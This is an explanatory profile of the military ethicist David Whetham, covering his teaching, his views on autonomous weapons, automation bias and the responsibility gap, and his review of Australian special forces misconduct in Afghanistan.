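# David Whetham on military ethics and AI-enabled autonomy in the armed forces

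## Who is David Whetham, and what ideas does the work rest on?

David Whetham is a British military ethicist who teaches officers. He is Professor of Ethics and the Military Profession at King's College London, where he also directs the Centre for Military Ethics. Military ethics is the study of what members of the armed forces may do, what they owe to other people, and how they should decide when the rules give no clear answer. It has long dealt with killing, obedience and the treatment of civilians, and more recently with drones, software that recommends targets, and weapons that can attack without a further human decision. Whetham has contributed to the debate over these technologies mostly by teaching and by advising the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD), and only occasionally by writing.

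### A career at the staff college

Whetham studied philosophy at the London School of Economics, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in War Studies at King's College London, according to his author page at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Before and during the last years of his doctorate, he worked as a BBC researcher and helped with elections in Kosovo. His permanent post at King's dates from 2003, according to his university staff profile, *Professor David Whetham*. He received a personal chair, a professorship granted on individual merit, in 2018.

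Whetham works at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, the part of the UK Defence Academy that prepares officers for higher command and staff work. He delivers or coordinates the ethics teaching for two to three thousand British and foreign officers a year, some of whom are taught by colleagues. In a podcast interview, the Australian Defence College's *Professor David Whetham (Part 1)* (2026), he recalled that around 2001 the main staff course gave ethics ninety minutes, with a lecture on the just war tradition followed by a discussion of whether ethics still applied to modern warfare. The subject now takes up several weeks. Whetham credits much of that growth to students who came back from deployments after 2001 wanting to make sense of their experiences.

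That history largely explains why the armed forces listen to him. Many senior British officers have studied military ethics on courses he runs, and he insists that academic work on the subject should be useful to them. He told the interviewer that an academic can study long-range weapons from an ivory tower or talk to somebody who has launched a Storm Shadow cruise missile. Whetham's students and several of his research partners belong to the institution whose conduct he assesses, so a reader may reasonably wonder how willing he is to criticise it. He does criticise the MoD in public, though, and he spoke in a personal capacity when he gave evidence in Parliament in 2025.

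The staff profile names four advisory bodies: the Defence Medical Services ethics committee, the MoD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, the ethics panel of the Army's 77th Brigade, and a standing panel of ethics experts for the Australian Defence Force. The profile is undated, so the list needs checking. Whetham described the three British roles as current in September 2025, in evidence printed in APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025). He also said he had just become academic director at the Royal College of Defence Studies, which teaches senior officers and officials.

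The Ministry of Defence set up the AI panel in 2021 in a purely advisory role. Whetham is on the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024), and the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record him attending in February 2025. He is not among the attendees in December 2025. One missed meeting is weak evidence that he left (another academic member from February was also absent), so September 2025 is the latest firm date for his membership. The only evidence of his membership of the Australian panel is the undated profile. Australia had earlier, in 2020, appointed him to contribute to its inquiry into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan.

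### The Centre for Military Ethics

King's established the Centre in 2015. Whetham (2017) explained in *King's Centre for Military Ethics* that it was needed because armed forces around the world wanted more ethics teaching than the few professional military ethicists could supply in person. The Centre therefore produces material that other people can teach from. Its first online courses were free, and the licence let any staff college reuse a section for non-commercial purposes if it gave credit and left the section uncut. In one module, *Armouring Against Atrocity*, experienced soldiers discuss how to keep moral standards from slipping on operations. The Romanian staff college in Brasov was the first military institution to adopt the courses. The Centre also makes packs of playing cards with ethical questions for soldiers to debate.

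This rests on a distinction between training and education. Whetham (2015) says in *Why Does Ethics Matter for the Military?* that training teaches a soldier what to do in a particular situation, while education equips the soldier for situations that nobody rehearsed. Hard cases are best discussed beforehand with the people who may face them.

The fullest account of how well the teaching works is King's College London's *Saving Lives thorough Military Ethics Education*, a case study the university submitted to the national exercise that grades British research and its influence. It reports nearly 30,000 users in 162 countries between the 2016 launch and October 2020, and 70,187 hours of video watched. That is a little over two hours per user, enough for an introduction. The evidence for the larger claim, that the teaching changes conduct and saves lives, is letters from officers and course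 feedback. Of 461 officers at the Colombian War College, 96.3% reported a positive effect on their professional lives. But the university is making the case for its own work, and positive feedback does not show that conduct improved. Showing that would require comparing how units behave with and without the teaching, which the case study does not do.

### From chivalry to drones

Whetham began by studying medieval war. In *Just Wars and Moral Victories*, Whetham (2009) examined a puzzle about chivalry. Medieval commanders professed a code of honour but widely used surprise and deception, which suggests that the code was only for show. Yet on many other occasions they gave up an advantage rather than use a trick, which makes little sense if the code meant nothing.

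Whetham argued that both kinds of behaviour make sense once the historian recovers the moral and legal thinking of the time. People then understood war partly as a way of settling a legal claim, and deception could sometimes be compatible with the rules. The rules had a real purpose, which was to allow a fight to produce a result that both sides could accept. On this reading, a lord who took a disputed castle by means his rivals thought foul might hold the castle without having settled the dispute.

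In the second half of the Australian interview, the Australian Defence College's *Professor David Whetham (Part 2)* (2026), Whetham showed the same concern with what a victory settles. He distinguished conflict termination, when the enemy has stopped shooting, from conflict resolution, when the enemy no longer wants to shoot. He was answering officers who suspect that ethics handicaps them against a ruthless opponent, and he summed up his view in a phrase he credited to Nelson, "victory with humanity". He offered thin evidence for it, pointing to the Russian armed forces, whose disregard for the laws of war he took as a symptom of poor organisation. The example of one badly run army does not establish that restraint helps a well-run one to win. The medieval case does not transfer easily either, because knights on opposite sides often shared a code and an interest in ransom, and modern enemies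 may share neither.

Whetham's view that the principles of military ethics change little, though their application changes a good deal, led him from medieval norms to new technology. He told the PLuS Alliance, a partnership of universities, in its *Fellow Spotlight* (2018) that for two and a half thousand years people have greeted each new way of fighting by announcing that the old ethics no longer applies. The rule that a force may target only people who have made themselves liable to harm covers a drone strike or a cyber attack as much as a battle between massed armies. But the old principles assume that a person is doing the judging, so anyone who holds this view still has to show how they apply when software does part of it.

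His recent research includes a large project, now finished, on human augmentation and human-machine teaming with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MoD's research body. He has started another on evacuating casualties by drone. In Afghanistan, a Chinook helicopter could bring a medical team to the wounded. Whetham told the Australian Defence College that after Ukraine it would be irresponsible to fly one into the front line, and that drones are an obvious possible substitute. He wants to find the ethical problems before the technology arrives, so that it has a better chance of working.

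### The ideas a reader needs

Whetham opened his inaugural lecture with the paradox that deliberate killing is the worst crime in ordinary society, yet the state expects and rewards it in war (King's College London, *Professor David Whetham delivers an ethical Inaugural Lecture*, 2019). The *just war tradition* is the body of thought about when and how such killing can be right, and it covers two sets of questions. The first (*jus ad bellum*) is about whether to go to war at all, including whether the cause is just and whether force is a last resort. The second (*jus in bello*) is about conduct in the fighting, above all whether soldiers spare civilians and keep unavoidable harm in proportion to the military gain. A country that repels an invasion has good grounds for going to war, but its pilots still violate *jus in bello* if they bomb a crowded market to spread fear.

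The *law of armed conflict* turns much of this into binding treaties and customary rules. Whetham has long argued that the law is not enough on its own. Even where it is perfectly clear, he wrote in 2015, it marks out a range of permitted actions, and someone still has to choose among them. Suppose an officer may lawfully strike a house in which an enemy commander is sleeping. The law may leave open whether to wait a day for a better opportunity, at some risk to the officer's own troops. *Rules of engagement*, the orders on when and how a force may use weapons, are narrower still. A patrol may have orders to fire only if attacked, even where the law would let it attack enemy fighters first.

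For the choices that remain, Whetham teaches three approaches. Take a corporal at a checkpoint whose sergeant has begun to rough up a prisoner.

- *Consequence-based ethics* looks at results: what will happen to the prisoner, to the patrol and to the local people who hear of it.
- *Duty-based ethics* looks at obligations, here the duty to protect a prisoner and the duty to respect the chain of command.
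- *Virtue ethics* judges conduct by the character it expresses, and so asks what a brave and honest soldier would do.

Whetham's online course, King's College London's *Ethics and Decision-Making in Modern Warfare*, combines the three approaches in a method called ethical triangulation. The corporal's case is fairly easy, since all three favour stepping in. Whetham calls this sort of case an ethical challenge, meaning that a right answer exists and the soldier has to find it. In a dilemma, any action breaks some genuine commitment. Triangulation can show a soldier which commitments are at stake in a dilemma, but it does not settle which approach should prevail.

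An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though the UK has used a narrower definition than most. With a person *in the loop*, someone must approve each action, as when a drone crew decides to release each missile. With a person *on the loop*, someone watches and can intervene. For example, a ship's crew may let a defensive gun fire on incoming missiles by itself while an operator stands ready to stop it. *Meaningful human control* is a stricter standard that requires people to keep enough understanding, time and authority over a system to direct its use of force. For example, an operator who must approve a new target every ten seconds is in the loop but has very little control.

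A *decision support system* sorts information or recommends actions to a person who makes the decision, for example by flagging one van in hours of drone video as a likely weapons carrier. Its risk is easy to underrate because it does not fire weapons itself. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explained the risk to the MoD's panel in December 2025, at the meeting Whetham did not attend. As the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) summarise the talk, such a system can present a civilian as a combatant, and harm follows only if a person both believes the output and acts on it. Much therefore depends on whether the user can challenge or disregard the output.

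Whetham gives the example of a staff officer called Emily who is 61% confident in a plan. A commander who knows Emily's record can judge how much to trust that figure. When software gives the same figure, he told the Australian Defence College, the commander needs to know how often the software has been wrong and what the figure is based on. People often skip that step. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Whetham calls it "machine bias" and compares it to drivers following a sat-nav into a river they can see.

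The *responsibility gap* is the claim that when an autonomous system does wrong there may be no person who can fairly be blamed.

### How much Whetham has written about AI

David Whetham has published very little on AI by academic standards. His staff profile at King's College London lists seven books and a selection of papers and chapters, and none of the titles mentions AI. The closest works are *Cyber Warfare Ethics* (2021), with Michael Skerker; a 2022 survey, with seven co-authors, of staff officers' views on drugs and devices that enhance the brain; and *Public Drone Perception* (2023), whose first author is Marina Miron, a researcher at the King's Centre for Military Ethics.

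The sources for Whetham's views on AI itself are slighter: a blog post with his King's colleague Kenneth Payne, the unscripted Australian interview, and his parliamentary evidence of September 2025. The evidence, about five minutes of prepared remarks followed by questions, is the most deliberate statement under his name alone. He gave it to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), an informal group of members of both Houses without the powers of a select committee. APPG AI published the session as a mixture of transcript and summary, and the secretariat added its own takeaways and recommendations, so Whetham's prepared remarks deserve more weight than the bullet points printed after them.

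The rest of the work was collaborative. A King's team led by Whetham made the AI Knowledge Tree, an online teaching tool on AI ethics, for Dstl. He also "assisted in the development" of the MoD's AI ethics principles, according to King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The principles are ministry policy and a panel advised on them, so their wording is poor evidence of what Whetham himself would have written.

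## Does Whetham think machines should decide when to use force?

David Whetham thinks machines might make better ethical decisions than people most of the time, but he doubts that they would cope with the rare situations in which a mistake is worst. He has not called for a ban on autonomous weapons or argued for leaving the choice of targets to them, and he expects some autonomy to arrive whatever governments promise. He states this view most fully in the 2019 blog post he wrote with Kenneth Payne. Before that he wrote about drones, which raised a different problem because people still flew them and decided when they fired.

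### Drones with a crew

In *Killer Drones* (2013), Whetham addressed public concern about the accountability, legitimacy and fairness of drones. Accountability concerns who answers for a strike, which is hard for outsiders to establish when an intelligence agency carries it out in secret. Legitimacy concerns whether a state may strike at all in a country where it is not at war. People who call drones unfair usually mean that the crew sits thousands of miles away and risks nothing. According to the article's abstract, Whetham thought that people often misunderstood what these systems were. His subtitle, "the moral ups and downs", suggests that he saw benefits as well as drawbacks.

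In the same year he wrote a chapter, "Drones and Targeted Killing: Angels or Assassins?", for Bradley Jay Strawser's collection *Killing by Remote Control*. Targeted killing is the planned killing of a particular person. A state can do that with a rifle or a jet, so an objection to targeted killing is not necessarily an objection to drones. Whetham returned to the oversight of such killing in *Targeted Killing* (2015), an essay for a symposium on a proposed accountability regime for drones. He also published "Drones to protect" in a human rights journal that year. Exaly's list of his papers, *David Glenn Whetham* (2024), shows 12 citations for "Drones to protect" and 8 for "Killer Drones", both modest counts.

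His work on public opinion has dealt with civilian drones. In 2021 he and Marina Miron began a six-month project on drones that fly to the scene of an emergency, according to King's College London's *Defence Studies Academics to research the ethical use of drones* (2021). The team planned real-world trials, community surveys and expert interviews, partly to see whether people would come to see such drones as normal. Their 2023 paper, *Public Drone Perception*, probably grew out of this work. The university described public trust as the main barrier to aerial surveillance. This view suited its partner, WECORP, which had founded a drone surveillance company.

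People's views on emergency drones are a poor guide to their views on armed ones unless they judge the two alike, which they may do to some extent. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, raises the possibility that people treat military AI as an extension of the AI they already know. But someone who welcomes a drone that reaches a car crash within ninety seconds may still object to one that picks its own targets.

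### How autonomy gets in

The post with Payne appeared on Defence in Depth, the research blog of the Defence Studies Department at King's. Whetham and Payne began with the official British assurance that a person would always be in the loop, or at least on it, for life-or-death decisions. They thought this ignored defensive systems that would be useless if they had to wait for an operator. A missile that comes over the horizon twenty kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second, arrives in 67 seconds. At three times that speed the crew has 22 seconds, and several missiles may come at once. They therefore thought autonomy was "likely to creep in through defensive systems", whatever a government's stated position. They expected it to spread beyond those systems, because nobody has a firm definition of a defensive weapon and no armed force wants to fall behind.

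The first half of this was already true, because ships have carried guns that can engage incoming missiles automatically since about 1980. The claim that autonomy would spread further was bolder, and it has support from inside the armed forces. Group Captain Andrew Tidmarsh, an RAF officer who researches autonomous weapons, told APPG AI in September 2025 that they were fast becoming inevitable, because operations at machine speed leave no alternative. Tidmarsh works on strategy for a command that is adopting AI, so he is not a neutral source, but his view is good evidence that the pressure towards autonomy exists.

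Whetham and Payne used a case from the Falklands War to challenge the idea that a government could contain autonomy with a checklist, letting a system fire only when a target meets certain legal conditions. In 1982 an aircraft approached the British fleet on an intercept course, with an apparently hostile profile. Both the law and his rules of engagement permitted Admiral Sandy Woodward to fire, but he held back. The aircraft was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. Woodward later said he had asked at the last moment whether its track matched an airline route.

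A better checklist could prevent a repeat of this case, since anyone who knows the story can add airline routes to the list, and software would check them faster than an admiral's staff. But somebody had to think of that question first, and the next misleading target will probably require a different one. Whetham and Payne observed that it is not clear how to build a system that would "continue to ask questions" after a target has met every criterion its designers thought relevant.

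### Better on average?

Whetham and Payne thought that in most situations, anything that follows a few straightforward rules will outperform a human expert. Machines do not get angry or tired, and the two men called fatigue the single largest factor in bad ethical decisions. If machines are linked, they can all learn from one machine's mistake. (A fault in shared software can also produce the same mistake everywhere at once.)

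They offered no evidence for the claim about tiredness, but decades of psychological research support the one about rules. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. The formulas usually did as well or better. But experts make such predictions repeatedly and can later check them, and commanders get far fewer chances to do either.

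Tidmarsh gave APPG AI newer evidence from his own research. On a British Army test built around ethical scenarios, AI models came closer to the Army's values than its officers did. They also scored higher for empathy and honesty, and were more sensitive to morally important features in briefly displayed scenes. But a good answer to a set scenario does not show how a system would act on bad sensor data while an enemy tries to deceive it. Tidmarsh himself wanted to keep human control, but to ask whether the person is in the right part of the loop.

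In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage armed forces to devalue the people they target, and that they erode the moral agency of those who do the killing. They reject the idea that dispassion makes killing more humane, pointing to the history of systematic killing, in which calm procedure made atrocity easier. A machine feels no anger, but it also lacks the reluctance to kill that has sometimes saved lives.

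A machine might still make fewer wrongful attacks in a given battle, but an army that finds killing easy may attack more often, and an error rate per attack would not show the change. Whetham and Payne did not consider this, which seems the most serious omission from their case for machines.

Their own reservation was that ethics is hard to code. A commander may have to choose between seeking the greatest good overall and treating everyone as having an equal claim to care. People can leave such conflicts partly unresolved, and their judgement may shift as events unfold, but a programmer must settle the matter beforehand. The objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because current language models learn from vast numbers of examples and can weigh competing considerations without a fixed formula. It is still hard to predict how a model will weigh them in an untested case.

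### The rare case

Whetham and Payne conceded that machines might raise the average but argued that the extreme cases "make the difference". Their second example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in 1983. His screen showed an American nuclear attack under way, but he refused to believe it and did not report an attack. Whetham and Payne thought that a report would probably have led to a Soviet launch. A launch was less certain than they suggested, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide, although they would have had only minutes and a false report to work with.

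A machine that makes fewer mistakes on average than people do can still kill more people, as an invented example shows. Suppose a navy has to judge 10,000 approaching aircraft and boats. Human crews wrongly fire on 50 of them, killing two people each time, or 100 in all. A machine makes ten mistakes. Nine kill two people each, and the tenth brings down an airliner with 300 people aboard. The machine makes a fifth as many mistakes as the crews but kills 318 people, more than three times as many.

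The machine can be the safer choice under the same invented numbers. Its nine small mistakes kill 18 people, while the crews' mistakes kill 100, so it kills fewer people on average if it destroys an airliner less than about once in 37,000 contacts. Testers would need roughly 110,000 realistic trials without such an error to be 95% confident of a rate that low. Simulations could provide that many trials, but they would contain only the traps that their designers thought to include.

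The example also makes the crews look too reliable, because they never shoot down an airliner. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an attacking fighter. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The investigators thought stress and fixation on the task might have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data.

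Woodward and Petrov are famous because their stories ended well, so they are a biased sample of what people do under pressure. The Vincennes had a person in the loop and accurate data available, yet it shot down Iran Air 655, the kind of disaster that Whetham and Payne imagined an autonomous system causing in Woodward's place. A crude rule against firing on a climbing aircraft might have prevented it. The case shows that a human decision is a safeguard only if the person still has room for doubt, though it does not show that machines handle rare cases better.

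Keeping people on hand to catch exceptions can also introduce errors. Later work in Meehl's tradition found that experts who may overrule a formula tend to see too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. Letting a human veto a machine's decision to fire is safer for civilians than letting a human fire against the machine's advice, but a mistaken veto could get a ship's crew killed.

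### False certainty

The danger that most worried Whetham and Payne lay in software that advises commanders as well as in weapons. They saw great promise in such software, since AI had already found new winning strategies in games and might help commanders understand what is happening in a confusing conflict. But doubt makes planners cautious, and automation bias means that an apparent answer removes the doubt. They feared the temptation to act confidently on "an answer" more than they feared the answer being wrong. Patience, which Whetham counts among the military virtues, is hard to sustain when software gives commanders a reason to act.

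They cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the case fits well. President Kennedy held back from an air strike partly because his air commanders could not promise to destroy every Soviet missile on the island. If software had put the chance of success at 97%, the strike might have looked safe. That figure could have been right about the missiles the Americans had found but left out the tactical nuclear weapons they did not know were there.

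One remedy is to build machines that report their own uncertainty. Whetham and Payne noted that AI systems already weigh uncertainty with Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in. They also mentioned the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who favours machines that are unsure what people want and therefore find out before acting, so that people avoid the fate of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Whetham and Payne thought such machines might work, but that they might also become "indecisive ditherers", and that overconfident people might still end up with overconfident machines.

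The Woodward case illustrates a further difficulty, which is that a Bayesian system spreads its probability only over the possibilities its designers gave it. If those are a fighter and a reconnaissance aircraft, an airliner gets no probability. The system then assigns a 100% probability to the aircraft being military, even when it cannot determine which of the two types it is.

### What Whetham told Parliament in 2025

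Whetham began his evidence to APPG AI by saying he would not give the expected warning about how terrible autonomous weapons are. He was "cautiously optimistic" that AI could help the armed forces act more ethically without making them less effective. His example was the casualty evacuation project, in which AI would help sort the wounded by urgency, though this is a much easier case for optimism than a weapon.

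His sharpest criticism concerned the word "autonomous". Some MoD lawyers, he said, reserve it for a system that sets its own tasks in an unbounded environment without any human input. Hardly anything fits that description, so the UK can say it does not have autonomous weapons. Under questioning he called this approach "disingenuous" and said the UK should adopt a proper definition. He and Payne had made much the same complaint in 2019, when they said official policy ignored the autonomy of defensive systems, but this time he explained how the definition makes that possible.

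Whetham has come closest to answering whether machines should decide when to use force by saying he would rather admit that systems can have some autonomy within bounded areas, and then ask what human control is appropriate. Under this approach, a ship's captain might let a defensive gun fire by itself at incoming missiles in one sector of the sky for one hour. Whetham did not say how tight the bounds should be or whether a machine may choose human targets within them, and much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons is about these questions.

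Whetham sounded more hopeful about the law than he had in 2019. The UK holds that the law of armed conflict applies to any technology and that autonomous weapons need no new legal framework. Whetham agreed that existing law could be enough if the MoD works out how human responsibility operates in practice. Otherwise, he said, the law becomes "a comfort blanket rather than a protection". This is compatible with his 2019 post, which objected to relying on legal checklists alone.

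He also rejected the suggestion that developers must take the blame because nobody can court-martial an AI. A military dog acts on its own initiative, he pointed out, yet nobody court-martials the dog or places all the blame on its breeder. The breeder's or trainer's role may be relevant, but the handler and the commander who deployed the dog are still accountable. The comparison only partly addresses the responsibility gap, because a handler has usually spent months with the dog, and a commander may not be as familiar with a piece of software.

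Whetham was worried about how little officers know about AI. He cited a study, finished that year, of students on the Advanced Command and Staff Course. The students valued AI and saw its relevance to their work, but they lacked the basic understanding to exploit it or use it ethically. He added that staff officers in general know less about AI than they think. Many of them go on to decide what defence buys, which leaves them exposed to "snake oil salesmen" with a bespoke system to sell. He offered the AI Knowledge Tree as one way to clear up the confusion.

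Whetham did not repeat the 2019 warning about false certainty when he spoke to APPG AI, though officers who overestimate their understanding of AI are poorly placed to question its answers. This does not mean he had changed his mind, since he was speaking briefly and returned to automation bias in the 2026 Australian interview.

Whetham raised a new concern about dependence on other people's infrastructure. He said the British armed forces can do little without Microsoft and would struggle to coordinate anything without WhatsApp and Signal. He noted that a US administration could compel a private company to lock judges of the International Criminal Court out of their own case materials. In a crisis, somebody else might control the "off switch". Whetham did not rank sovereignty, security and ethics in his remarks, though the secretariat's summary put them in that order of priority. A state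 that owned its servers could still use them to pick the wrong targets. When a questioner asked who was more likely to misuse AI, Whetham named hostile outsiders as the more immediate danger, but added that unclear accountability would leave room for the British government to misuse it later.

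## Who is responsible when AI-enabled force goes wrong, and why does character matter?

David Whetham holds that the people who build, authorise and use an AI-enabled system remain answerable for what it does, however much it decides by itself. He has said this only briefly in his own name, but the King's team he led worked the idea out in more detail for developers. His fullest study of responsibility is about Australian special forces in Afghanistan, not AI. People made the decisions in that case, and their institution still failed for years to hold them to account.

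### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about machines that go on learning after their makers have finished with them. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The argument then runs as follows:

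1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The commander who sent the aircraft could not predict that it would choose this target.
3. The programmers did not choose the target either. They built a system to make its own choices, and they may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because a machine cannot suffer punishment.
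5. So there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow added that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

In comments on military AI, researchers at the Australian National University accepted that nobody can wholly predict a system based on machine learning, but pointed out that people are often just as unpredictable. The difference, they thought, is that a soldier who carries out an order can answer for it as the last person in the chain, while a machine in the soldier's place cannot.

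The usual reply is to look for responsibility in earlier decisions. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. If Sparrow's commander knew that nobody had tested how the aircraft responded to surrendering troops, a court or a superior could judge the decision to send it anyway.

Whetham's comparison with a military dog, which he used in Parliament in 2025, is part of this reply. He takes it from the ethicist Deane Baker, his co-author on a book about special operations. The King's team develops it in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a card in the AI Knowledge Tree. A neighbour asks you to look after a dog you hardly know and leaves a note about its food and favourite toy. You answer for what the dog does, but the neighbour shares the accountability if the note left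 out its dislike of postmen. This version helps with the commander who does not know the software well, because it treats a careless handover as a fault in its own right.

The team concludes that a dog's behaviour never leaves accountability in doubt. But its card on control, *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, describes a well-trained police dog that acts out of character after an unexpected change in its surroundings, and the team accepts that the handler may have done nothing wrong. This example is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion, and it is very close to the case that troubled Sparrow.

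The two cards are consistent only if answering for an outcome differs from deserving blame for it. A third card, *Responsibility vs Accountability, what is the difference?*, draws roughly that distinction and warns that a sound decision can end terribly through bad luck. The handler may owe an explanation, and perhaps compensation, without being guilty of anything. Under the reply, somebody therefore answers for a death, which an armed force can arrange by rule, but there may be nobody to blame. For a rare accident that seems acceptable, since blameless human errors also kill people in war. A force that uses thousands of such systems can estimate how many errors to expect, even if it cannot foresee any particular one, so it cannot claim to be surprised when they happen.

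### Advice for developers

The Knowledge Tree's main card on the subject, *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, turns the reply into practical advice. The team made it with Dstl and built it around the MoD's own principle, so it shows what Whetham was willing to teach, but not which words were his. Somebody must own the risk for each part of a system, including parts from outside suppliers, from development until the MoD retires it. Developers should make each decision traceable to a person or team. They should also give operators a way to override the system, and train it to consult them when it is uncertain.

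The most demanding instruction is that duty holders, who formally accept responsibility for a system, should refuse a system unless they are satisfied that their control is adequate to the risks. This matters because it forces a decision before anyone gets hurt. But an officer who refuses equipment that the MoD has already paid for may need some courage, which they cannot get from a card.

Lines of responsibility that are clear on paper may also weaken in practice. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* criticises treating accountability as either present or absent. It argues that automation can greatly reduce how far anyone in a military answers for harm.

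In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) makes a broader objection. She considers work on responsible design important, but thinks it centres on legal compliance and has left the responsibility gap open. She traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for making a pledge, and takes it to mean answering to other people, including those against whom force is used. The King's card is open to this criticism because it has a passage on obtaining consent but none on the people a weapon might hit, so a developer could follow all its advice without thinking about them.

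Whetham agrees with Schwarz that a lawful act can still be wrong. They differ more over which question to ask first, as Whetham asks how the armed forces can use AI well, while Schwarz wants to start with whether the present course is likely to lead to a more violent future.

### The Afghanistan Inquiry

Whetham's review of Australia's Special Operations Command examines how responsibility can fail even in a force that had a chain of command, rules of engagement, lawyers and written reports. Major General Paul Brereton, also a judge, led the inquiry into alleged war crimes and reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people. His team interviewed 423 witnesses over four years, according to King's College London's *Professor David Whetham appointed by the Australian Defence Force* (2020).

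Brereton asked Whetham to explain why soldiers had knowingly committed murder between 2007 and 2014, why apparently nobody reported it, and whether senior commanders could or should have known. In *Special Operations Command*, Whetham (2020) relied on interview transcripts and Samantha Crompvoets's study of the unit's culture. He thought the sources agreed well enough to support some reliable conclusions, but warned that the inquiry had accepted hearsay and that his material lacked accounts from the victims and their families. *Afghanistan Inquiry*, a page from the Inspector-General who ran the inquiry (IGADF), describes a later review that rejected complaints of bullying and coercion of witnesses. The full review is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it.

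Whetham found that standards eroded gradually. Soldiers risked their lives to capture suspected insurgents, then saw many of them go free within days for lack of evidence. Some responded by planting a weapon or a radio on a detainee, a practice known as a "throwdown", to keep him in custody longer. Whetham inferred that once this was a habit, soldiers could also plant such items beside a body to justify a killing.

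The rules on opening fire loosened in a similar way. It became acceptable to shoot an apparently unarmed person who ran from a landing helicopter, if soldiers thought the runner was heading for a firing position or hidden weapons. "Running became a death sentence, even for women and children," Whetham wrote. Reports recorded the dead as manoeuvring tactically. According to the accounts he read, a newcomer on some rotations had to shoot a prisoner to be accepted.

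The people who should have stopped this were badly placed to do so. Junior officers watched from a distance while patrol commanders, experienced non-commissioned officers, cleared compounds. An officer whom the soldiers did not accept could lose his special forces career. Headquarters rewarded high numbers of enemy dead, and some unit lawyers polished the reports. Whetham observed that a reader of those reports would have thought the unit was following the rules, while anyone on the ground would have seen something entirely different.

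He explained the killings partly by saying that three normal restraints on lawbreaking had weakened: belief that the rule is right, fear of other people's disapproval and fear of punishment. He did not offer this as an excuse, and he rejected the idea that the soldiers were confused about the law, since nobody executes a handcuffed prisoner by mistake.

Whetham judged senior leaders more harshly than Brereton, who found no evidence that commanders at troop, squadron or task group level knew of the crimes. Whetham found it hard to attribute the lack of oversight to disinterest, because so many witnesses said that knowledge of the crimes was widespread. The transcripts are not enough to establish who knew what. But his case against the leaders holds even if they did not know, because they had a duty to find out and the same names kept appearing in suspicious reports.

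Whetham made three recommendations. Everyone in the command should learn what causes war crimes, partly from its own members' on-the-record accounts of how standards had slipped. Discussing ethics should become routine at every rank. Both individuals and the organisation should answer for what had happened.

King's College London reports that Australia accepted the recommendations in full. In its *Afghanistan Inquiry Reform Plan* (2021), the Australian Department of Defence accepted responsibility for failings in "systems, culture and accountability". The Australian Department of Defence (2024) lists reforms including ethics education, an ethics framework and measures on commanders' accountability. The list is evidence of effort, but it does not show that soldiers now behave differently.

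The case suggests a lesson about AI, though Whetham did not draw one. A targeting model trained on the unit's reports would have learned to classify people who run from helicopters as combatants. Even if every recommendation had been traceable to its data and to a named officer, the model would still have picked out innocent people. Automatic records such as drone video might help, because soldiers cannot rewrite them as easily as a report, but somebody in authority still has to want to review them.

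### Character and surroundings

The British armed forces rely heavily on virtue ethics, which treats good character as a habit that people form by repeatedly doing the right thing. Whetham (2021), in *What Senior Leaders in Defence Should Know about Ethics*, supports this approach but denies that character can fully protect anyone from exhaustion or group pressure. He cites an exercise at the Norwegian Military Academy in which severely sleep-deprived students expected to shoot at dummies. The targets turned out to be real people, and 59% of the students still fired when ordered to, though the organisers had disabled the rifles. The exercise gives some support to the claim about fatigue that he and Kenneth Payne made without evidence in 2019. But Whetham gives no figure for rested students, so the order itself may explain part of the result.

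Much of his advice to leaders is therefore about the conditions people work in, such as letting them sleep, giving clear orders and avoiding impossible demands. In 2002 a US Army War College report found that units had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days, which left them little choice but to lie about having completed it. The MoD could create the same problem with AI if it required more ethical assessments than its project teams had time to do.

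Leaders should also welcome "reasonable challenge", a policy the MoD adopted after the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war. Whetham told the Australian Defence College that reasonable challenge starts with the leader, because nobody will risk speaking up to a commander who takes criticism as an insult. The 2021 article connects this advice to AI only briefly, in a warning about machine bias, but it could go further, since an officer who doubts a machine's recommendation needs a commander who will listen.

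Some people are nevertheless more likely than others to behave badly. In a 2019 study of peacekeepers in *Military Psychology*, Magnus Lindén, Whetham and three colleagues concluded that a "latent core" of dark traits, including manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, explains individual differences in unethical attitudes and conduct. Researchers infer this common factor from the overlap between separate measures. Whetham's Afghanistan review also listed authoritarian attitudes and a preference for social hierarchy among the traits.

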